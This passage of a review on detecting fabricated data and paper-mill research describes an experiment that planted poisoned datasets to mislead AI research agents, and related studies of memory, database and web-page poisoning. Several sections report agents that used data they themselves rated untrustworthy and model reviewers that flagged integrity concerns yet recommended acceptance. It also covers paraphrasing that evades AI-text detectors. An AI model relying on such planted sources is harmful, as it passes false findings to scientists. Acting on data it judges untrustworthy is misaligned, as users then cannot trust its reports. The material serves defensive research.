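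All three models got important relationships wrong. The last row of the table comes from regressions that predicted a patient's functioning at discharge from the other 11 variables. R² is the share of the variation that the predictions explain. A regression fitted to Claude's data had a negative R² on real patients, which means it did worse than predicting the average for everyone. Functioning at discharge was also much too predictable among Claude's invented patients, where the same kind of regression had an R² of 0.634, compared with 0.262 in the real data.

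Some of Claude's records were also internally inconsistent. In 24, the patient received more rehabilitation than the length of stay allowed, even with a generous daily limit, and one patient started rehabilitation on or after the day of discharge. No records in the real data or the GPT and Gemini datasets showed excessive amounts of rehabilitation.

Correlations may not reliably expose data fabricated by a language model. Momosaki and colleagues generated only one dataset with each model, and they could measure the errors because they had the real records. An investigator without comparable records might find a correlation of 0.7 between waiting times for surgery and rehabilitation believable. The models also had no information about the real correlations, which a fabricator might find in published research.

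### Edited copies of real datasets

A fabricator who changes part of a real dataset has less to imitate, because the untouched columns keep their missing values, digit patterns and correlations. If the fabricator changes only the outcomes, the baseline table remains genuine, so Carlisle's method cannot detect the changes.

Checks of correlations can reveal large edits, but they miss small ones. Suppose 200 patients' scores before and after treatment have a correlation of 0.5, and someone replaces 10% of the later scores with values that have a similar spread but no connection to the earlier ones. The correlation falls to about 0.45. Chance typically moves a correlation by about 0.05 in a sample of this size, so even an investigator who knew the true correlation couldn't detect the change. Replacing all the later scores would bring the correlation close to zero, which is easy to spot.

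Bradshaw and Payne's experiment comes closest to testing this. Their most sophisticated fakes began as copies of real samples and largely preserved the correlations. Two neighbouring genes had a correlation of 1.0 in the real data and 0.97 in the fakes. The digits still revealed the fakes, but the procedure had replaced every value. If only a few values were altered, most of the digits would be genuine, and nobody seems to have measured how much harder detection would be.

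Comparing the data with the original is more promising, as Carlisle's discovery of the altered participants suggests. If two unrelated patients have a one-in-ten chance of agreeing on each of ten measurements, the probability that they agree on at least eight is about 1 in 2.7 million. Two datasets of 500 patients each contain 250,000 pairs, so chance would produce about 0.09 such matches, and a dozen would be strong evidence of copying. Correlated measurements make accidental matches more common, so investigators should first count the matches between datasets known to be unrelated.

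An AI agent that downloads a dataset could automatically run this comparison against public repositories. This would work only if one of them held the original, and the agent would also need provenance records to tell which copy came first. If the original is private, the hospital or laboratory that collected the data may be the only one able to show that somebody changed them.

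## An experiment with poisoned open datasets

An edited copy of a real dataset keeps so much of the original that tests on the data alone may miss the changes. Gyevnár and colleagues put such copies into online repositories to find out whether AI research agents would use them and whether a set of forensic checks would prevent this. They call the attack *indirect data poisoning* because the adversary has no access to the agent, its prompts or its training data.

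### Threat model and set-up

A research agent is a language model that can search for data, download it, run analyses and write up the results. In the threat model, an adversary downloads a public dataset, alters it to support a chosen conclusion and uploads the altered copy. A scientist later asks an agent a research question. If the agent finds and relies on the altered copy, the scientist unknowingly publishes a false finding, which the adversary can cite as independent evidence. The adversary doesn't need to write fake papers or give the model hidden instructions.

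The team chose five topics and made two planted datasets for each, with opposite conclusions.

| Topic | What the team falsified | Planted conclusions |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring discrimination | Added invented studies after 2021, where the real data end | The gap in callbacks is growing, or shrinking |
| Immigration and fertility in Europe | Altered values to create a strong correlation | Rising, or falling, immigration drives the decline in fertility |
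| Generative AI and motivation | Altered people's motivation scores after they lost access to AI | AI use raises, or lowers, later motivation |
| Police stops in Philadelphia | Added invented stops from mid-2018 to 2024 | The stop rate for Black drivers is falling, or rising |
| Self-driving cars in California | Invented mileage figures and fatal accidents, and relabelled the severity of others | Self-driving cars have more, or fewer, serious accidents than human drivers |

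Each planted dataset also had misleading documentation, such as a README file that argued for the false conclusion. One researcher made the datasets while another independently wrote the prompts, so the adversary did not know what the scientist would ask.

The team tested three agents: Anthropic's Claude Code (running Claude Opus 4.7), OpenAI's Codex (GPT-5.5) and Google's Gemini CLI (Gemini 3.1 Pro). For each topic they received a one-sentence prompt, a more detailed one, and a long one that asked for critical analysis. None of the prompts mentioned a dataset. With five repetitions, this made

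3 agents × 5 topics × 2 conclusions × 3 prompts × 5 repetitions = 450 runs.

To avoid spreading misinformation, the team kept the planted datasets in private repositories on GitHub, Hugging Face, Kaggle and the Open Science Framework. The agents searched these sites through a program that held the team's access key and changed the label marking a repository as private, so the planted datasets appeared among the public ones. Nobody outside the experiment could download them. The team told the agents to use this program before searching the wider web, which may have made them more likely to find the planted data than in ordinary use.

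Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the runs. A researcher also scored 45 of them by hand, and the two sets of scores agreed well (Cohen's κ of 0.80, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

### Results without defences

The agents downloaded the planted dataset in 84.22% of runs. The attack was a "full success" in 49.56%, meaning that planted results reached the agent's statistics or conclusions without a caveat or warning. Since statistics alone were enough for a full success, some of these runs may still have reached a sound conclusion. Another 9.78% were partial successes, in which the agent used the planted results but raised a caveat or noticed something wrong.

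The direction of the planted conclusion made no measurable difference. Full success was most common with Gemini (62.0%), followed by Claude (55.3%) and Codex (31.3%). By topic, the rate ranged from 35.6% for self-driving cars to 68.9% for AI and motivation, a newer question on which the models may have had weaker priors.

The agents flagged a problem in only 27 runs (6.0%), and in 23 of those they attributed it to an honest error. The critical prompt reduced the share of write-ups with a planted conclusion from 61.33% to 26.67%, but did not reliably increase detection. The reduction came partly from agents never downloading the planted dataset and partly from agents discarding it as unsuited to the question. An adversary could undo some of this protection by making the dataset easier to find or a better match for the question.

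Some agents that had both datasets questioned the methods of the genuine one but accepted the planted one, whose documentation claimed that the original was flawed. One agent incorrectly wrote that the planted study was pre-registered. Another credited the planted dataset with a citation that belonged to the original.

*DRNOISE* (2026) measured a similar failure with documents instead of datasets. Adding one misleading document reduced the accuracy of four strong research agents by 66.0 to 87.7 percentage points. The agents switched to the planted answer on 72.6% to 98.1% of the questions they had answered correctly without the document. Access to correct evidence therefore gives agents little protection unless something makes them compare the sources.

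### The five-part audit

Gyevnár and colleagues then tested two defences that any user could add to a prompt. The first, a "scientist persona", told the agent to be intellectually honest, statistically rigorous and critical. The second combined the persona with an audit of each dataset, in which the agent had to:

1. Look for credible publications that use the dataset.
2. Check signs of popularity, such as downloads, stars and citations.
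3. Calculate simple statistics and look for anomalies, such as impossible values.
4. Compare the dataset with others on the same or closely related topics.
5. Consider whether somebody might have manipulated it deliberately.

The agent ran and scored each check separately, then combined the scores into an overall risk rating. This experiment also had 450 runs, 150 for each condition, and used only the one-sentence prompt, which had been the most vulnerable.

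| | No defence | Persona | Persona and audit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Agent used the planted data | 86.0% | 80.7% | 40.0% |
| Full or partial success | 77.33% | 55.33% | 8.67% |
| Agent flagged a problem | 8.0% | 30.67% | 77.33% |

Full success fell to 16.67% with the persona and to zero with the audit. Zero in 150 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.5%, and the uncertainty is greater for topics unlike these five. With the audit, agents recognised the problems they found as deliberate manipulation in 58.67% of runs, compared with 14.0% with the persona alone.

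Even with the audit, agents analysed the planted data in 60 of the 150 runs. In most of these, they either identified the manipulation or kept the planted results out of the write-up, but 13 runs ended in partial success. A model may recognise a bad source and still use it. In *Beyond Belief* (2026), five language models read false notices about matters such as payments. Without a defence, they carried out harmful actions on 27% to 99% of the notices they themselves rated untrustworthy. A safer design would have software block any dataset rated high-risk.

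The three agents often missed different cases. Flagging a dataset whenever at least one of them objected would have raised the detection rate with the audit by 18.67 percentage points, to 96%, but it would also have produced more false alarms. If each agent independently flagged 2% of genuine datasets, the combined false alarm rate would be almost 6%.

#### Which checks the agents relied on

The team used logistic regression to find which of the five scores best predicted a high-risk rating, and reported the results as *odds ratios*. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), and an odds ratio is the factor by which the odds change when a predictor changes. Disagreement with related datasets had the largest odds ratio, at about 648, followed by statistical anomalies at about 145, missing publications at about 33 and low popularity at about 30. An odds ratio of 648 would raise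 a probability of 1% to 87%, and one of 30 would raise it to 23%.

These numbers are weak evidence of which checks detect fraud best, because the regression predicts the agent's own rating, which the agent built from the same five scores. A large odds ratio shows that the agent gave a check a lot of weight, and the agent could do that even if the check were misleading. To measure how well each check detects fraud, researchers would have to compare its scores for planted and genuine datasets, or repeat the audit with one check removed at a time.

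The two reputation checks look particularly weak. Most of the platforms count an owner's downloads of their own dataset, and an adversary can create fake accounts to make a dataset look popular. A bad dataset can also acquire a good reputation without any deception. Gibson, White and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence of unreliable data and poor data provenance*, examined two Kaggle datasets, on stroke and diabetes, that gave no information on when, where, why or how the data were collected. They found 125 studies that had used the data to build clinical prediction models, and evidence that three of the models had been used in clinical practice.

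Nobody has established who made these datasets or whether anyone intended to deceive. But an agent looking for publications and popularity would find plenty of both. Retraction Watch's *Kaggle removes problematic stroke dataset for copyright infringement* (2026) reports that one of the two was still online in July 2026, and that a new preprint justified using it as "widely adopted". The third check might have worked better, since Gibson said in Retraction Watch's *‘Comically bad’ datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes* that basic checks would have shown instantly that the data did not look real.

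### Agreement between datasets

Comparing a dataset with others on the same question is potentially the most useful of the five checks, because a fabricator has to make the planted values fit data that other people collected, as well as look realistic. The agents compared scales, distributions and column structures informally, but a simple calculation shows what this comparison can detect.

Suppose k genuine datasets give estimates of an effect with mean m and standard deviation s. If the estimates follow a bell curve, another genuine dataset should fall within

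m ± t × s × √(1 + 1/k)

Given k genuine datasets, the estimate from another genuine dataset should fall within mean ± t × SD × √(1 + 1/k) 95% of the time, where t comes from Student's t distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. If the mean is 0.10 and the standard deviation is 0.05, five genuine datasets give a t of 2.78 and an upper limit of 0.25, so a planted estimate of 0.40 falls outside the range. With two datasets, t is 12.7 and the upper limit is 0.88, so the same estimate falls inside it.

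The check therefore needs several genuine datasets for comparison. All five topics had at least one, because the team built each planted dataset from real data. An obscure or new question may have none, and then the agent cannot run the check.

Genuine data may not cover the part of a dataset that the adversary invented. The planted hiring and police datasets extended real records into later years. Their earlier years could match the originals perfectly, and an agent would need a separate source to check the later ones. In the experiment, though, added rows were not clearly harder to detect than altered ones. Codex detected the manipulation most often in the hiring data (57%) and least often in the police data (30%). Claude detected it in only 30% of the hiring runs. Each percentage comes from only 30 runs.

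As with studies in a meta-analysis, disagreement between datasets doesn't show which one is wrong. If an adversary planted several datasets that agreed, a genuine one could look like the outlier. The team never tested this, because only one planted version of each dataset was online at a time. Genuine datasets can also disagree, for the same reasons genuine studies do.

None of the planted datasets was designed to pass the audit. The team used low-effort methods and assumed an adversary with few resources, so the experiment shows that the audit works against a careless fabricator. A more careful one could easily remove simple anomalies, as the trials with GPT-4o and detailed instructions showed. Avoiding disagreement would limit the adversary more, because the planted effect would have to stay close to the genuine ones. In the example with five genuine datasets, a planted estimate of 0.25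 would just pass, but adding it would raise the simple average only from 0.10 to 0.125. The adversary would do much better against an agent that used only one dataset, since that agent might report 0.25.

### What the false positive rate leaves out

In three of the 150 audit runs (2.0%), the agent recommended against using a genuine dataset. All three datasets contained real statistical anomalies. Gyevnár and colleagues attribute the mistakes to how the agents weighed the five scores against one another, since no single check had identified the data as poisoned.

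The 2.0% is a share of runs, and each run could involve several genuine datasets, so it is not the share of genuine datasets that the audit wrongly rejects. Every run also had a planted dataset available. An agent that has found one obviously manipulated dataset may judge the rest more leniently than an agent told to look for manipulation that has found none.

*Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) describes a detector for planted entries in the stored memory of AI agents. Its developers first measured false positives only in sessions that contained poisoned entries. When they tested it on harmless sessions with 13 models, it raised a false alarm in about 41% of the sessions. The detector works quite differently from the audit, so the audit's false-positive rate may not rise in the same way, but finding out would require runs in which all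 the data are genuine.

Even if the false positive rate really is 2.0%, a sensitivity of 77.33% means that only 28% of flagged datasets would be planted ones if one dataset in a hundred is planted, and only 4% if one in a thousand is. That may be acceptable if a warning only leads the agent to look for a second source, but it would be a poor basis for deleting datasets from a repository.

### Prompts that make a model suspicious

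The audit takes more work than telling a model to be careful, but general warnings can have a serious drawback. In *Oracle Poisoning*, Kereopa-Yorke, Diaz and colleagues (2026) planted false facts in a database that AI agents use to answer questions about software. In one test, they invented a function that supposedly protected a program against a common attack. They asked nine models whether the program was protected, and the models accepted the false claim in all 269 valid answers. Trust was much lower with open-ended questions, between 3% and 55% in the three models tested.

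The team then tried two follow-up prompts. In the general one, they asked the model whether any of the data could be unreliable and told it to reassess. In the specific one, they named the planted function and asked whether an attacker could have inserted it.

| Model | General prompt, poisoned data rejected | General prompt, clean data rejected | Specific prompt, poisoned data rejected |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
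| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 100% | 96.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 96.7% | 96.7% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.3% | 73.3% | 100% |

After the general prompt, the models rejected clean data exactly as often as poisoned data. When sensitivity equals the false positive rate, positive predictive value equals the base rate, so a rejection provides no information about whether the data are poisoned. A test on poisoned data alone would have made this prompt look excellent.

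The specific prompt's results are less impressive than they appear, because whoever wrote the prompt already knew which function was fake. The results also lack a matching figure for clean data, so the prompt might have made the models reject a genuine function just as often.

Giving the models a second source worked better. When they could also search the source code, where the function did not exist, the share that still trusted the database fell from 100% to between 0% and 25%. Most pointed out the contradiction and recommended further investigation. But there were only ten trials per model, and related datasets rarely contradict each other so clearly. The result still supports the idea behind the audit's fourth check, and an adversary would have to poison both sources to defeat it.

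Asking a model to check a particular claim can also help. In *Trusting the Tool* (2026), language models reviewed code alongside notes that were sometimes false. Three versions of DeepSeek disputed false alarms more readily than false assurances that the code was safe. When instructed to check the claim, one of them refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms.

A sceptical tone from the user has a weaker effect. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (2026) examined 149 answers that relied on web pages the researchers had planted. Sceptical questions made the models more likely to add a warning, but ChatGPT still added one in only 53.8% of cases and Gemini in 29.4%. In *InquiTree* (2026), agents repeated studies more often as the number of fake results increased, but they didn't get better at choosing the fake ones.

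The audit's fifth check is a general warning about manipulation. The other four give the agent something to verify, which may be why it rejected so few genuine datasets. This explanation is untested because the team did not try the warning on its own.

Models released since the experiment may be better at detecting planted data but may also reject more genuine data. *DISCERN* (Huang, Tapia-Pacheco et al., 2026) tested how well eight models check the quality of biological datasets, some with deliberately introduced defects. Each model also received eight clean datasets, and together the models correctly accepted only 19 of 64. GPT-6 Astra handled real defects best but accepted just one of its eight clean datasets, while Claude Opus 5 accepted five. The defects were technical problems such as contaminated samples, not planted fraud, and eight clean datasets per model is a small sample. Still,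 an audit that made few false accusations with GPT-5.5 could make many more with its successor, so users would need to retest it on genuine data whenever they changed models.

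## Recognising paper mill papers by their wording

Most documents in an evidence pool come without data that an agent could audit, but the agent can still check their wording for a paper mill's stock sentences. A mill may change only the gene, the type of tumour and the results from one cancer paper to the next. Any one of these papers may look ordinary, so finding the repetition requires comparing many of them, which software can do much faster than a reviewer.

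### Tortured phrases

Fabricators also copy text from published papers. Journals use plagiarism checkers that search for matching strings of words, so some fabricators run the text through software that swaps words for synonyms. The software also swaps words within technical terms, turning "artificial intelligence" into "counterfeit consciousness" and "breast cancer" into "bosom peril". Guillaume Cabanac, Cyril Labbé and Alexander Magazinov called the results *tortured phrases* in 2021.

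No specialist would write "counterfeit consciousness" for "artificial intelligence", so the phrase is strong evidence that a program altered the text. It is weaker evidence that anyone invented the results, because an author who ran the experiment may have copied only the introduction, or disguised sentences from their own earlier paper.

Cabanac and colleagues built the Problematic Paper Screener, a public website that searches the scientific literature for tortured phrases, using a list that volunteers extend when they find new ones. It also looks for a few other traces, such as text from SCIgen, a program that students wrote in 2005 to generate nonsense computer science papers. Someone still has to read the matching papers, because some matches are innocent. "Profound learning" is a tortured form of "deep learning" in a paper on neural networks, but it could be a normal expression in an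 essay about schools.

The screener can't find a phrase that nobody has listed, or a mill paper whose template is in correct English. Cabanac and Labbé, writing with a Retraction Watch editor in Social Science Space, describe some fake papers as little more than machine-generated phrases strung together, and those are the easiest to catch. Language models can reword a passage without breaking up its technical terms, so new papers are less likely to contain tortured phrases. But older papers remain in circulation. According to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, one investigation identified 712 problematic genetics articles, and 97% of them were still uncorrected.

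### Learning the style of retracted papers

A classifier can learn patterns that nobody has listed. An early example is Papermill Alarm, which compares titles and abstracts with those of known mill papers. Adam Day, who developed the tool, found similarities to mill papers in 1% of the studies listed on PubMed, according to Chemistry World.

*Analyzing the Evolution of Scientific Misconduct* (Bless, Waldis and colleagues, 2025) compared the wording of retracted papers with that of highly cited papers from the same years and fields. In computer science, "developed rapidly" and "becoming more and more" were more common in the retracted papers. In all fields, the non-retracted papers used cautious words such as "likely" more often. Retracted papers also repeated nouns more. The number of different nouns divided by the total number of nouns averaged 0.57 in retracted papers and 0.68 in the others.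 Used alone to identify retracted papers, this ratio would have an AUROC of about 0.67. Part of the difference could come from length, since longer texts repeat more words. Honest authors who write in a second language may share some of these habits.

Bless and colleagues then trained classifiers on equal numbers of retracted and non-retracted papers. They report an F1 score, which combines sensitivity S and positive predictive value P:

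F1 = 2PS / (P + S).

The best classifier scored 0.93 for paper mill papers but only 0.80 for papers retracted over falsified or fabricated data. Flagging every paper in a balanced set would score 0.67. The score for falsified or fabricated data is probably lower because a researcher who changes the data can write the rest of the paper normally.

The team also tried to estimate how much of a whole collection resembles retracted work, without judging single papers. This method treats the collection as a mixture,

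(1 − α) × G + α × R,

where G and R are the word patterns of non-retracted and retracted papers, and finds the α that makes the observed words most probable. For paper mill content, it gave estimates of up to about 15% when the test text contained no retracted material at all. An operator could not use it to tell a clean collection from one in which a tenth of the papers came from mills.

### A classifier for cancer research

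Baptiste Scancar and colleagues screened cancer research on a large scale in *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research* (*BMJ*, January 2026). They trained a classifier on the titles and abstracts of 2,202 cancer papers that the Retraction Watch database lists as retracted paper mill products. They did not use full texts because these are often behind paywalls.

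They also needed 2,202 genuine papers as controls. A random sample of cancer research would have included undetected mill papers, so they chose groups in which they expected very few:

- about a third came from Sweden, Finland and Norway, which had no paper mill retractions in the database
- another third came from four prestigious journals, *Cell*, *Cancer Cell*, *Molecular Cell* and *The EMBO Journal*, with authors from other countries
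- 600 were among the most cited cancer papers from Taiwan, where most people speak Mandarin but the database had only one such retraction
- 101 came from Chinese institutions and had appeared in the same four journals.

The team removed any control about which readers had raised concerns on PubPeer, a website for comments on published papers.

The classifier uses BERT, a 2018 language model that is small by current standards. BERT can read only 512 tokens at once, so Scancar and colleagues split each title and abstract into sentences. In training, each sentence had its paper's label. To score a new paper, the model estimates the probability that each sentence comes from a mill paper, then averages these probabilities. If five sentences have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.95, 0.4 and 0.7, the score is 0.75. One stock sentence in an otherwise unusual abstract therefore has limited influence.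 The team set the threshold for flagging a paper to keep false positives low.

The researchers tested the model on papers it had not seen. Some came from the Retraction Watch data, and a larger set came from lists compiled by experts in image manipulation.

| Source of mill papers | Mill papers flagged | Controls wrongly flagged |
|---|---:|---:|
| Retraction Watch | 239 of 276 (87%) | 12 of 275 (4.4%) |
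| Image experts | 2,698 of 3,094 (87%) | 27 of 3,100 (0.9%) |

The sensitivity was 0.87 in both tests, and the specificity was 0.96 in the first and 0.99 in the second. The model also flagged 72% of 873 cancer papers in which other researchers had found wrong or unverifiable DNA sequences or cell lines. This is supporting evidence because the model had no information about those errors. Honest laboratories make such errors too, so the 72% isn't a measure of sensitivity.

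The team then ran the model on 2,647,471 cancer papers from 1999 to 2024, and it flagged 261,245 of them, or 9.87%. The flagged share rose from around 1% in the early 2000s to more than 15% in the early 2020s. It passed 10% in 2022 among the tenth of journals with the highest impact factors, a measure of how often other papers cite a journal.

#### How many of the flags are wrong

Scancar and colleagues estimate that if one cancer paper in ten came from a mill, about 30% of flagged papers, some 78,000, would be genuine. The estimate depends heavily on the error rates and base rate used. The table gives the positive predictive value for three possible base rates.

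| Share of papers from mills | With the Retraction Watch error rates | With the image experts' error rates |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 3% | 38% | 76% |
| 10% | 69% | 92% |
| 20% | 83% | 96% |

The 3% is an earlier estimate for biology and medicine as a whole, and the team expects cancer research to be worse affected.

The number of flags also contains information about the base rate. With the Retraction Watch error rates, a literature in which 10% of papers came from mills would have 12.6% of its papers flagged, which is more than the model found. Solving for the base rate B that fits the observed share gives

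B = (flagged share − F) / (S − F),

where S is the sensitivity and F is the false positive rate. The result is 6.7% with the Retraction Watch error rates, which would make 41% of flags wrong, and 10.4% with the other set, which would make 8% wrong. Both calculations assume that the classifier makes mistakes on ordinary cancer papers as often as it did on the controls, which is doubtful.

### National style and prestige

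Few of the controls resemble a routine paper from a Chinese hospital. Most mill papers in the training data had Chinese authors, and common topics included microRNAs (short molecules that regulate genes) and lung cancer. Most controls came from elite journals or Nordic countries. A classifier could do well on this data by learning the differences between Chinese and Nordic English, or between routine and prestigious research, without learning anything about fraud. Inspecting BERT doesn't readily show which differences it uses.

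Earlier screens have drawn similar criticism. According to The Transmitter's *Neuroscience journal retracts 13 papers at once*, the journal's editor, Bernhard Sabel, treated a Chinese hospital affiliation and a private email address as warning signs. His critics at least knew what the criteria were. Sabel also questioned the authors and spent more than a year investigating the papers by hand.

Scancar and colleagues acknowledge the problem and respond by analysing the model's errors. In the two tests, it wrongly flagged only 39 of 3,375 controls. It missed 433 of 3,370 mill papers, and 90% of the missed papers had first authors in China, compared with 47% of all the papers tested. They argue that a model that simply flagged Chinese writing should have produced many false positives and should not have missed so many Chinese mill papers.

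Comparing 90% with 47% is misleading, though, because the 47% includes the controls, few of which were Chinese. The tests covered 6,745 papers, about 3,170 of them Chinese. If at most 5% of the controls were Chinese, as in the training data, then 89% to 94% of the mill papers were Chinese. A model that missed Chinese and other mill papers at the same rate would also have about 90% Chinese papers among its misses.

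The model cleared roughly one Chinese mill paper in eight, which rules out the crudest version of the criticism, that it simply flags every Chinese paper. But measuring how often it flags genuine Chinese papers requires testing it on genuine Chinese papers. The training controls included just 101, all from journals that publish a tiny and unusual part of the country's research. The Taiwanese controls help to separate language from fraud, but they are also unusual because the team chose the most cited papers.

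In the United States the model flagged about 2% of papers, so its false positive rate on genuine American papers can't be much above 2%. In China it flagged 177,907 of 497,672 papers (36%), which is compatible with very different error rates. The table assumes a sensitivity of 0.87.

| True share of Chinese cancer papers from mills | Implied false positive rate on genuine Chinese papers |
|---:|---:|
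| 10% | 30% |
| 20% | 23% |
| 30% | 14% |
| 40% | 2% |

If the specificity of 0.99 held for Chinese papers, about two in five of those papers would have to come from mills. That's possible, but nobody has shown it. The best test would be for investigators to check the underlying data for a random sample of ordinary Chinese papers. Scancar and colleagues suggest manually verifying a larger and more varied set of Chinese papers.

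Until then, excluding every flagged paper from an AI system would be risky. The model flagged 22% of papers on gastric cancer and 20% of those on liver cancer, both common in China. Excluding them could remove much of the genuine evidence on these diseases along with the fabricated papers.

### How mills may be adapting

The number of flagged papers rose exponentially until 2022 and then declined slightly. Scancar and colleagues offer three possible explanations: publishers have become better at stopping mills, mills have switched to new templates written with AI, or PubMed hasn't yet listed all the recent papers. Slow listing would reduce the number of flagged papers, but it would lower their share only if mill papers took longer to be listed than other papers.

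Better policing and new templates are harder to tell apart, because both would make flags rarer. A test on confirmed mill papers from after 2022 could help, since a drop in sensitivity would point to new templates, but journals take years to identify and retract such papers. The model's sensitivity has already varied with publication date. A quarter of the mill papers it missed dated from 2014 or 2015, although only 8% of the papers tested did, which suggests that some older templates were rare in its training data. The team has kept the model and its code private, and the three journals now testing it don't tell authors about flags.

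Mills can also switch to a new kind of paper altogether. Spick (2025), in *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*, found 341 papers that each used NHANES, a public survey of Americans' health and diet, to link a single factor to a single disease. About four a year appeared from 2014 to 2021, but 190 appeared in 2024 before 9 October. Richardson and Spick (2025), in *Meeting the challenges posed by mass-produced manuscripts and click-data science*, attribute the surge in such papers to the combination of open datasets, more computing power, machine learning and generative AI.

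These papers use real data, so checks for invented numbers won't help much. Their study design is formulaic, and rewording the abstract doesn't change that. A screen could look for studies of one factor and one disease in one public dataset, but honest researchers publish such studies too. The search shows that formulaic papers have become common, but not how many came from mills.

#### Detectors of AI-written text

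If mills now write with language models, detectors of AI-written text are a possible replacement. *Black-Box Detection of LLM-Generated Text Using Generalized Jensen Shannon Divergence* (Chen and Khisti, 2026) divides these detectors into two groups. The first group consists of classifiers trained on labelled examples, which work well but need retraining when the subject or the language model changes. The second group calculates statistics such as how predictable the words are.

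Their own method, SurpMark, belongs to the statistical group. A small language model reads the text and calculates the surprisal of each token,

surprisal = −log p(token | earlier tokens),

which is high if the token was hard to predict. SurpMark sorts the tokens into a few levels, from predictable to highly surprising, and counts how often each level follows each other level. It then measures whether these transitions are closer to those in a collection of human texts or a collection of AI texts. The method exploits a difference in rhythm. After a surprising token, language models tend to return at once to a very predictable one, more so than people do.

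Rewriting can weaken such signals. In *Paraphrasing Evades Detectors of AI-Generated Text* (2023), Krishna, Song and colleagues paraphrased AI-generated texts with a language model trained for the task. This reduced the share detected by DetectGPT, a well-known detector, from 70.3% to 4.6% at a false positive rate of 1%. Rewriting can also make detectors less likely to mistake human writing for AI text. In *GPT Detectors Are Biased Against Non-Native English Writers* (2023), Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that seven detectors misclassified an average of 61% of essays by non-native speakers as AI-generated. After ChatGPT enriched the essays' vocabulary, the average fell to 12%.

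Both results are three years old, and newer detectors may handle rewritten text better. They also concern detecting text written by AI rather than text written by a paper mill. No published study seems to have measured how well the *BMJ* classifier recognises mill papers after a language model has reworded them. Rewording takes little effort and would break up the stock sentences, so the classifier would probably miss more mill papers, but it may also rely on topics and claims that rewording would preserve.

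Even a perfect detector of AI text would now be poor at identifying mill papers, because many genuine papers also contain AI-written text. According to Slashdot's *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews*, which repeats a report in *Nature*, the American Association for Cancer Research found that 23% of abstracts submitted to its journals in 2024 probably contained AI-written text. Fewer than a quarter of authors had disclosed using AI, although the publisher requires it. If all mill papers and 23% of genuine papers contain AI-written text, and a tenth of papers come from mills, only about a third of the papers the detector flags will be mill papers. That share will fall as more genuine papers contain AI-written text.

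### Web pages and reports

The *BMJ* classifier could be useful for a retrieval collection of cancer papers, since it needs only titles and abstracts and has already screened millions of papers. It probably won't work well on other kinds of documents without retraining. Scancar and colleagues excluded even clinical trials and literature reviews on cancer, because they expected mills to use different templates for them. Company white papers and health websites differ from laboratory studies far more than clinical trials do.

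Training a new classifier requires labelled examples. Retractions supply them for scientific papers, since each retraction records that a publisher investigated a paper and withdrew it, though publishers' standards vary. Nobody keeps a comparable record for web pages and reports. Operators could train a classifier on fake documents written by language models, but it may then learn patterns specific to one model and, like TAB-AUDIT, miss most documents from a newer one.

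A classifier trained on mill papers would also probably miss a ghostwritten paper from a corporate campaign, because such a paper is closer in style and prestige to the controls than to the mill papers. A cheap campaign that posts hundreds of similar pages is easier to detect because the pages may share sentences, and an operator can search for that repetition without labelled examples.

### Asking a language model to judge

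An operator without labelled examples could ask a language model to judge whether the research in each document is sound. Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *BadScientist*, tested this on papers about AI. They had GPT-5 write papers about experiments that never took place, and gave it strategies for making the papers persuasive, such as claiming very large improvements, comparing against weak methods or adding elaborate statistics. Three older OpenAI models, o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1, then reviewed and scored the papers.

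To decide which scores counted as acceptance, the team had the models review 200 real submissions to ICLR, a leading AI conference. A strict threshold of 7 gave an acceptance rate closest to the conference's 31.7%. The lenient threshold, 6.667, was the score above which human reviewers had accepted at least half of the papers. Papers that claimed very large improvements did best, with 67.0% passing the strict threshold and 82.0% the lenient one. Papers with selective comparisons did worst, but 32.0% still passed the strict threshold, about the same as the conference's acceptance rate, and 49.0% passed the lenient one.

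These percentages come from the preprint. In the abstract of the version published in July 2026, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report acceptance rates of "up to 18%" and don't explain the change. The two figures add up to exactly 100%, so one may be a slip, but the team may also have changed the experiment. It is unclear how often the reviewers were fooled. Both versions report that detection attempts did little better than chance.

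The reviewers sometimes noticed problems and recommended the paper anyway. At least one reviewer raised an integrity concern about 31% to 52% of the papers, depending on how GPT-5 had made them persuasive. Even when o4-mini raised such a concern, it scored at least half of the papers high enough for acceptance.

Jiang and colleagues then tried two instructions on 50 real and 50 fabricated papers. In one, they asked the model to check for fabrication as part of its review, and in the other, they asked it only to check for fabrication.

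| Model | Instruction | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Correct overall |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| o3 | Review and check | 81.6% | 44.9% | 67% |
| o3 | Check only | 98.0% | 84.0% | 57% |
| o4-mini | Review and check | 0% | 8.0% | 46% |
| o4-mini | Check only | 64.0% | 74.0% | 45% |
| GPT-4.1 | Review and check | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | Check only | 24.0% | 12.0% | 56% |

Guessing would be right half the time, and only o3 did clearly better. Even with the more successful instruction, only about 3% of o3's flags would be correct at a base rate of 1.9%. The instructions mostly changed how readily a model flagged papers. With the combined instruction, the share of papers that drew a concern from at least one reviewer rose from 57.3% to 86.0%, but the share that passed the strict threshold also rose, from 28.0% to 44.0%. Half of the papers were genuine, so some of the extra acceptances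 may have been correct.

Current models are much stronger than these reviewers and may notice more. But GPT-5 had no information about the reviewers and didn't revise its papers in response to their comments, as a determined fabricator could. The reviewers read only the paper and didn't run code or search the literature. Even a very capable reader may be unable to tell from a well-written account whether an experiment took place.

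Jiang and colleagues recommend that a paper flagged for an integrity concern be accepted only if a senior reviewer overrides the flag. This would stop a model from raising a concern and then ignoring it in the score. With o3's error rates, it would also send almost half of all genuine papers to a senior reviewer, and an AI system that answers questions within seconds has no such reviewer.

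## Tracing references, authors and networks of sites

A paper about an invented experiment still has to name earlier studies, authors, a funder and a journal. Investigators can look these up without judging the paper's content. They can also look up a website's owner and server, and any sister sites that publish the same articles.

### References to papers that don't exist

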